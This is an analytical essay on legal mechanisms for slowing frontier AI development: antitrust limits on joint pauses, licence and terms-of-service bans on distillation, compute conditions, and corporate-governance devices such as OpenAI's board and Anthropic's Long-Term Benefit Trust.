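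Companies did sign the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gives its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is nearly the opposite of a slowdown. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into regulation.

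In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had since begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. Anthropic might answer that it still favours slowing down, but a rival deciding whether to sign a joint pause would want to know which statement to rely on.

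By early December no frontier developer appears to have signed an agreement with its rivals to slow down or stop.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Under the per se rule, American courts normally condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, without weighing the benefits. A pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes the Supreme Court's statement of the rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Court did not apply the rule in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, but it weighed the limits and still struck them down. AI companies would struggle to argue for the same exception, since each can build models without agreeing on anything with the others.

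Developers might argue that a pause limits research and not output, because customers can still buy the existing models. Regulators have acted against agreements to hold back technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a ruling. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Both cases concerned agreements to slow down a safer product, whereas a pause in AI would be meant to slow down a dangerous one. That is a real difference, but the companies would have to prove it.

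The main obstacle to a safety defence under the rule of reason is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A professional body had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition was beneficial, so a court could not accept the argument that competition was too dangerous for one industry.

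Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall on people who never bought anything. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the argument failed in 1978. He adds that a company's lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

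A written commitment, notification, inspection and penalties help make a pause work, but they also help prove that an agreement exists, which makes the pause easier to challenge under antitrust law. Having the companies communicate only through an auditor reduces that risk only a little. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer had made separate deals with toy makers to restrict their sales to warehouse clubs. Each maker wanted assurance that its rivals would do the same, and the appeals court upheld a finding that the makers had in effect agreed with one another. A clause under which each company's promise takes effect only when its rivals sign would be similar evidence of an agreement.

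Even a public offer carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, for using an investor call to signal that it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The Commission could object even if the rival did not accept. Anthropic's conditional offer in June had the same structure, though regulators would have much less reason to object to a general statement about safety than to one about prices.

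| Design | What a company promises its rivals | Likely antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Nothing | Low |
| Common safety tests, with no limit on speed | To use the same tests, if anything | Fairly low |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor or supervisor | Nothing directly, but one company's failure can stop another | Substantial |
| A formal joint pause | To stop when the others stop | High |
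| A pause required by statute | Nothing | Very low |

Felstead's analysis supports every row except the one on common tests, which is an estimate. Europe may be more receptive. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement under which nearly all the region's washing-machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on customers' bills. AI developers could cite that decision, but a pause would stop work on their best systems, while the washing-machine makers gave up only their worst products and kept competing to make better ones.

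### Lawful ways to cooperate

**Safety standards** are the easiest agreements to defend under antitrust law. Companies can jointly develop tests and reporting formats as long as each decides for itself what to build and how fast. The process also has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of the safety code, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A standard can slow development indirectly, since a thorough test takes time. But Amodei's second step combines common standards with limits on the rate of progress, and the limits carry most of the legal risk.

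The National Cooperative Research and Production Act fits joint research on safety or testing well, but not a promise by the members of a joint laboratory to stop their own research. In 2004, Congress extended the Act's limit on damages to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

Companies can seek **advance review** by sending the Justice Department a draft agreement and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. General guidance would not bind them either, and the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comment on new ones on 23 February 2026. The Mercatus Center responded that collaboration in AI can help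 competition. Felstead would like the new guidelines to describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being condemned automatically.

Legislation is the only complete solution. Congress could exempt a pause from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, or it could order developers to stop at a set level of capability. Felstead prefers an order, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. An order would also bind companies that would never sign a contract, whereas an exemption would not remove the prisoner's dilemma. Rivals can lobby together for either law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since 1961.

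In the meantime, developers might be able to use an older statute, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence to antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate pandemic medical supplies in 2020. Officials would have to find that fast AI development threatened national defence, which is unlikely while the administration is telling companies to press ahead.

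By early December neither Congress nor the antitrust agencies appear to have granted an exemption for AI safety cooperation.

### Is antitrust a barrier or an excuse?

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that frontier developers want to work together to prevent a catastrophe but fear liability. This fear can deter cooperation even if a court would eventually approve it, because a cautious lawyer will advise against it. Amodei likewise calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

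*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Critics have reason to be suspicious, because a pause tends to preserve each company's existing lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their effort was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies themselves. Altman partly agreed that they need not wait, saying that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

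Altman is right about most of what the companies have done so far. A company can admit evaluators, publish test results or delay a model on its own. Sharing safety information is not much riskier under antitrust law. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities. A company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not doing these things is making an excuse.

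Felstead's concern is justified, however, when rivals make a binding promise to stop. The developers could show they are serious by drafting such a promise and asking the Justice Department to review it. If the department refused to approve it, they could ask Congress to address that specific obstacle. Approval would remove one of their main reasons for not signing.

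## Limiting development through licences and terms of service

If rivals use a developer's technology, the developer can limit what they build even if they have not agreed to slow down. If it keeps a model on its own servers, it can attach terms to every account. If it publishes the model's weights (its parameters, which anyone can then download and run), it can attach a licence to the download. A cloud company can also attach conditions to the chips it rents out.

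### What the current terms forbid

Most of the main developers' terms forbid competing with the developer, but none forbids building AGI as such. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes two exceptions to its ban on using output to develop competing models. A customer may build tools that classify or organise data if it does not share them, and it may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, contain neither exception and also forbid automated collection of output.

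Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are broader, barring customers from using the service to build any "competing product or service" or from helping anyone else to do so. Google (2026) bans the use of its AI-generated content to develop machine learning models, whether or not they compete with Google's. For software developers who build on Google's models, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid only the development of models that compete with the service, and these terms prevail if the two sets conflict.

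Licences for open weights can restrict who uses a model and what they use it for. Meta's current Llama licence no longer bars training on outputs, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out still needs separate permission. The BigScience research collaboration released its BLOOM model in 2022 under a responsible-AI licence, which bans listed harmful uses such as predicting that someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model, or a model distilled from it (trained on its outputs), must impose the same bans.

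| Terms | What they forbid | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | Using output to develop competing AI models | Private classifiers and fine-tuning OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI, individuals | Using output to develop competing models | Other models, without automated collection of output |
| Anthropic, businesses | Using the service to build any competing product | Products that do not compete |
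| Google, general terms | Using AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model | No stated exception |
| Google, Gemini API | Developing competing models, or extracting Google's | Models that do not compete |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 and later | Listed harmful uses, and use by the very largest companies without permission | Training other models, with "Llama" in their names |
| BigScience, BLOOM | Listed harmful uses | More capable models, with the same bans attached |

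A ban on competition is a poor substitute for a ban on AGI. A laboratory that built AGI only for its own research could argue that it had no product competing with OpenAI's, while a start-up selling a modest chatbot would clearly breach the terms. Anthropic's ban also widens whenever Anthropic enters a new business. An owner that wants to restrict capability could instead set a compute limit, as OpenAI did for Microsoft's use of its technology.

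The existing bans could still obstruct AGI development, because they cover more than training data. Code written by ChatGPT also counts as output, so a rival whose engineers use it to write their model's training software may breach OpenAI's terms, even if the model never learns from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would struggle to prove where the code came from, and the rival could switch to another coding tool.

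Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists its ban among the clauses that survive the end of the agreement. Anthropic's terms have a catch-all for provisions that must survive to serve their purpose, but OpenAI's do not. A customer that saved its outputs, let its subscription lapse and only then started training could argue that OpenAI's ban had ended. Adding the ban to the list of surviving clauses would close this gap.

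### Conditions and promises

A copyright licence permits acts that would otherwise infringe, such as copying a program. Copying can become infringement if the user breaks a condition of that permission, but breaking a promise that isn't a condition normally gives the owner only a contract claim. The difference matters because copyright binds people who never signed anything, and because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, without proof of loss.

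Robert Jacobsen, the plaintiff in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), managed a free software project for controlling model trains. A commercial competitor copied some of its files without the credits and notices that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and a federal appeals court held that these words made the terms conditions of the permission to copy, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. But the trial court later refused him an injunction because he had not shown enough harm.

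*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limits when a copyright owner can treat a broken licence term as infringement. MDY sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft, although Blizzard's terms prohibited bots. A federal appeals court treated the prohibition as a contractual promise. It added that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the user also does something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the work. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement.

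The wording "You may copy and modify these weights, provided that you do not use them to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP" has the best chance of counting as a condition. Fine-tuning downloaded weights involves copying and modifying them, so the condition could pass the *MDY* test. A customer that sends questions to a hosted model never copies its weights, so the owner will usually have only a contract claim against that customer, however carefully the condition is worded.

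### Whether copyright protects weights and outputs

A developer can enforce a licence condition on a model's weights through copyright only if someone owns a copyright in them, which is doubtful. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). People choose a model's design and training data, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up its weights. A developer could compare weights to compiled software, which copyright protects although a machine produces the final file. But a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, and nobody writes an earlier version of the weights.

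Outputs are even harder to protect. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not make the user an author. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in outputs to the customer. Anthropic makes its assignment "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so it might argue that a customer that trained a rival model never received those rights. But the same section also states that the customer owns its outputs, and there may be no rights in them to assign.

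Trade-secret law may help AI developers more. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website that gave them to anyone who asked. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public. An AI developer could make the same argument against a customer who collected millions of its model's answers, particularly if the customer used false identities. The argument would not cover weights that the developer had published itself.

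### Whether federal law displaces the contract

The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the developers' best case for arguing that their terms survive this rule. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect, under terms that banned commercial use. A buyer resold the listings. The appeals court enforced the terms, reasoning that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it.

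Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. The website Genius publishes song lyrics that it does not own, and its terms prohibited commercial copying. It hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court nevertheless held that federal copyright law preempted Genius's contract claim, because the claim was in substance about copying.

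A ruling closer to OpenAI's situation came in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from copying and selling public posts. X's users own their posts, as OpenAI's customers own their output, and the judge objected to X creating a private copyright system over the posts. OpenAI could reply that its ban covers one use of the output and leaves customers free to copy and publish it. It could also argue that text without a human author falls outside the Copyright Act, so the Act has less reason to override a contract about it. *Contractual Override* (2025) notes the statutory basis for the opposite view, which is that Congress made copyright owners' rights subject to exceptions, including fair use. A contract can prohibit what fair use allows.

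### How much weight to give the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that many of the restrictions in AI developers' terms of use are probably unenforceable. Users had repeatedly broken the terms, and developers had suspended some accounts but never sought damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against competition would be even harder to enforce in court than terms against harmful use. They also think there are good reasons not to enforce many of the terms, since they discourage honest research, limit competition and give developers something like copyright where none should exist.

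Lemley and Henderson also see "a certain hypocrisy" in AI developers that defend training on the public's data as fair use and then try to stop others from doing the same, as quoted in SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025).

Developers can answer some of these objections. Hypocrisy is not usually a defence to a contract claim, and a customer that clicked "I agree" made the developer a promise, while most authors whose work is in AI training data never received one. The absence of lawsuits might also mean only that suspending customers is cheaper than suing them. And because copyright law is poorly suited to AI, businesses need contracts more. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how companies use contracts to allocate what AI systems learn, which is often a more lasting advantage than any single output.

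These replies work best for a contract negotiated between two companies. They are weaker for standard terms that a developer imposes on millions of users and can change with 30 days' notice. To discourage such terms, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic ones and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

Henderson and Lemley concede that developers would have even fewer tools against misuse without these terms, but would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban. A statute can also strengthen a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to label AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. Legislators could support a compute limit in the same way, which would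 avoid most of the arguments about copyright.

Even a developer that wins in court may recover little. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $400,000 in a year and uses the answers to train a rival worth $50 million. Anthropic could claim at most $400,000, because its terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. California courts do not let a company cap its liability for deliberate injury, but in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), about a bottler accused of cloning a barbecue sauce, the state's supreme court held that this rule does not cover a pure breach of contract. OpenAI could recover more, because its agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the ban on training rivals, and lifts the cap for wilful misconduct.

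### The distillation disputes of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but published little of it. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, was more specific. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such a campaign is hard to detect by checking accounts individually. Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) reported the allegation as a violation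 of "corporate law". Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

TechInformed reports that Anthropic identified Moonshot partly from request data that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch. This is good evidence of organised use, though a large legitimate customer might also switch quickly. Proving what MiniMax did with the answers would require its training records. But a customer already breaches Anthropic's terms by using the service in order to train a competing model, whereas OpenAI has to show that the customer used the output to develop one.

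In July the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build its Kimi K3 system and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Export controls apply whether or not Moonshot accepted anyone's terms, so they may be a more effective threat than a contract claim.

As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued any of the companies it accused. Instead, they blocked accounts, improved detection and appealed to officials. Blocking an account takes effect immediately and doesn't require a court order, but it cannot remove what a rival's model has already learned.

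### Conditions on computing power

A company that rents out chips has more control over them than one that sells them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a printer company could not use its patents to stop people from refilling toner cartridges it had sold, even though it had sold them on that condition. A chip maker that wanted to ban the use of its chips to develop AGI would face the same rule, so it would have to rely on its contract with the first buyer. It could also restrict the software that the chips need, as Nvidia did in 2017 when it changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming chips to bar most use in data centres.

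A cloud supplier can also estimate how much training its customer is doing. Suppose it rents out 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, for 100 days. At full speed, they would perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A supplier enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need to measure how fast the chips run as well as count them, and it would miss any training the customer did through another supplier.

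Companies rarely publish their compute contracts, so it is hard to tell whether any supplier can withdraw capacity on safety grounds. Drafters could adapt a clause in OpenAI's business agreement that lets OpenAI suspend a customer to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes use that could reasonably result in a "credible risk of harm". OpenAI must try to keep the suspension narrow. In a compute contract, an independent party should judge the risk, because a supplier with its own AI business would gain from cutting off a competitor.

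### Who is bound when a model is copied twice

Suppose company A offers a hosted model under terms that ban using it to train competing models. Company B accepts the terms, trains a competing model on A's outputs and publishes the weights. Company C, which has never dealt with A, downloads the weights and trains a third model on the outputs of B's model.

| A's options | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|
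| Contract claim | Good if A can prove the use, unless federal law displaces the claim | None, because C promised A nothing |
| Copyright claim | Weak, because the outputs may have no author | Weak for the same reason |
| Trade-secret claim | Possible if B took answers on a huge scale by deception | Very difficult once B has published the model |
| Claim for interfering with A's contract | None, because B is a party to it | Possible if C induced B to break its promise |
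| Cutting off access | Immediate | No effect |

C may be safe even if it has its own OpenAI account. OpenAI's business agreement defines output as what the service produces from the customer's own input, and excludes responses generated for other users. So if A were OpenAI, C would not break this ban by training on answers that B had collected. Google's general terms cover AI-generated content from its services without limiting it to the user's own, so a Google customer in C's position would find it harder to argue that it had complied.

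In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model called Alpaca. They published the examples but asked people not to use them commercially, partly because of OpenAI's terms. That request could not create a contract between OpenAI and everyone who downloaded the examples.

A can improve its position by requiring B to impose the same ban on anyone who receives the outputs or a model trained on them, and to give A the right to enforce that ban. BigScience's licence includes the first requirement. But A's contractual protection ends once any company publishes a model without the ban, and A would then have to pursue that company while everyone else kept their copies.

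## Writing the limit into a company's charter, shares or trust

Contracts and licences mostly restrain other parties, but a company can also restrain its own future managers by changing what its charter allows or who appoints its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, as are most large American corporations, so Delaware law determines what such a limit can do, who can remove it and who can sue over it.

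### Five tools in Delaware law

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board of directors manages a company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board can drop a safety policy by itself, but to remove a limit from the charter it normally needs the votes of a majority of the outstanding shares.

The simplest limit is a purpose clause. Most charters let the company carry on any lawful business, but a narrower clause could exclude, for example, training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. If managers started such a run anyway, section 124 would let a stockholder or Delaware's Attorney General ask a court to stop it. The court has to be fair to outsiders, so it might award compensation to a cloud supplier that had already set aside chips for the run.

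A charter can also take a decision away from the board, for example by requiring a named outside body's consent before any large training run starts. Under section 141(a), that body would take on the directors' duties along with their power, so its members could face lawsuits and would want insurance.

A company can change who its directors are by creating a special class of share that earns nothing but elects some or all of the board. The holder gets a separate vote on any charter amendment that would weaken the share's special rights. If the company refuses to seat the holder's directors, the holder can seek a fast ruling under section 225 from the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court.

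The holder of the special share might not be able to veto a merger into a new company whose charter lacks that share. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders kept their vote on a merger because their charter protected them against changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The clause that grants the veto should include the same words.

A stockholder agreement is quicker to make because the other stockholders don't have to approve it. In February 2024 a Delaware judge struck down parts of an agreement that required the investment bank Moelis to get its founder's approval for most important board decisions. Within months the legislature added section 122(18), which lets a company promise a stockholder that it will not take specified actions without consent, as long as the promise doesn't contradict the charter. Such an agreement is also easy to end, because the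 company and that stockholder can agree to change it, much as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their ban.

| Tool | What it could do about AGI | Who can change it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Forbid a type of training | The board and a majority of shares | Any stockholder, or Delaware's Attorney General |
| Charter provision on the board's powers | Require an outside body's consent | The board and a majority of shares | Stockholders, and probably the outside body |
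| Special share class | Replace directors who would allow it | The board, a majority of shares and the class itself | The holder of the special share |
| Stockholder agreement | Give one stockholder a veto | The company and that stockholder | That stockholder |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) status | Let directors give weight to safety | The board and a majority of shares | Stockholders above a threshold |

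A charter can require more than a simple majority to amend it. Suppose the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. Under the default rule, they and the board could delete a limit on AGI without anyone else's support. If the charter required 80 per cent, they would also need about 60 per cent of the remaining votes.

The higher requirement should also apply to a move out of Delaware, which a majority can usually approve. Tesla's stockholders voted in 2024 to move the company to Texas. The limit should name affiliates too, because a charter binds only the company that adopts it.

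### How little public benefit status requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter, without specifying their relative weight. A decision is safe from challenge if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

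Suppose a board learns that its next model might be AGI. It could pause and give up $5 billion in revenue, or go ahead with extra tests. A court would probably uphold either decision.

Directors owe the public no duty on account of the public benefit, so someone harmed by a model can't use the balancing rule to sue them. The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit. The board sets the standards for that report, and the statute doesn't require the company to publish it.

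Only stockholders above a threshold can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's offer price in November 2026 was $83, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports, so the threshold at that price was:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

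Going public made such a suit far easier to bring. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so a 2 per cent stake would be about 340 million shares, worth $28 billion at the offer price. Even a co-founder, with about 240 million shares, could not have reached that threshold alone, but an advocacy group might raise the $2 million that is enough now that the company is public.

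Open Casebook notes that ordinary corporations don't impose even a $2 million threshold. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the board made the decision, so someone who bought at the offering can't challenge a training run from the previous spring. The threshold covers only suits over the balancing duty. It probably wouldn't apply to a suit enforcing a flat prohibition in the charter, which is a good reason to include one.

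Investors who want faster development can use the same right. A hedge fund with 24,100 shares could argue that a pause neglected stockholders' financial interests, but the directors would have the same strong defence.

That defence is the best argument for PBC status. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. A Delaware judge struck down their main defensive measure because directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't make a policy of putting such a culture ahead of stockholders' value. Ordinary directors can still defend caution as good for the business in the long run. A PBC's directors can pause mainly for the public's sake and say so openly, although they can also decide not to pause.

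PBC status isn't permanent either. Until 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to give it up, but the default is now a simple majority.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind, a London laboratory, tried to secure independence from Google after Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time of the sale, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. Neither company has published the agreement or named the board's members.

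If Google made that promise only to DeepMind, it was nearly worthless after the sale, because Google controlled both sides of the agreement. A promise to the founders personally would have been stronger, but they had become Google's employees and could waive it. The ethics board reportedly met once, in 2015, and then lapsed.

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure with Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, one idea was to use the kind of structure nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring.

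By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group waived £1.1 billion of its debt. Google could fairly have replied that it was paying for the research and would be held responsible for any harm.

DeepMind's legal position was no better. The sole owner of an English company can dismiss its directors and rewrite its constitution. Only an outsider with its own legal right, such as a trust with a veto share, could have prevented that. The founders could best have demanded such a share before the sale, when Google still wanted something from them.

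### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the formal independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. From 2019, a nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that took investors' money. The nonprofit's board chose its own members, so investors couldn't vote them out. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

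OpenAI's profit cap was meant to keep investors' interests from overriding the mission, but it did not limit what the company could build. In 2023 OpenAI reportedly arranged for the cap to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. The company then abolished the cap in its October 2025 restructuring.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the right to do so, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take jobs offered by Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at $86 billion.

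Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors told staff very little about why they had acted, which made it easy for employees to assume the worst.

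An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The episode therefore doesn't show how staff would react if a board stopped a model that many of them thought was dangerous. They might be more sympathetic to the board, or they might resent losing their work as well as their boss.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors could have let the company collapse, and Toner reportedly told executives that this might be consistent with its mission. But the staff would have continued their work at Microsoft, whose board had no such mission. A board that can stop only its own company therefore has to consider where its researchers would go if it did.

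Still, the structure let four people who did not hold a majority of the shares dismiss one of the most powerful executives in technology. The review found that they had acted within their discretion. They might have prevailed with a written explanation, a successor the staff trusted and enough cash to keep paying everyone.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic gives outsiders the power to choose directors but does not have them run the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share has no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors.

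The trust acquired this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. The board has since grown to seven seats, four of which belong to the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who holds each seat. The list implies that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

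The trust's majority lasted only weeks. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned in May, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, breaks ties, so his side could win any vote that split along those lines, though nothing suggests that any did. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, but it was still empty on 7 October. A vacancy of at least four months is a long time for a body whose main job is to choose directors.

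The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the listing would give the co-founders extra votes for the first time. The S-1 gives a single Class F share to a company owned by the seven of them. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

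| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Up to 49.9 per cent of general votes while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
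| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace the whole board in one election. The final prospectus came out in November. On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker described the same division of power between the trust and the founders.

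Accounts differ on what the trust can block. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

The charter that applied before the listing may explain the difference. As loops reads it, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, and Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could therefore veto the conversion of its own share, but it would have to work through its directors to stop a training run.

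Stockholders can also override the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the percentages. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore weakest when Anthropic's leaders and staff agree, as OpenAI's largely did in November 2023.

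One argument for this override is that the trustees answer to no electorate, so without it a mistaken or captured trust could do lasting damage. If the override also required the consent of an outside body, perhaps a court, it would still guard against a bad trust but would not leave the decision solely to the people the trust supervises.

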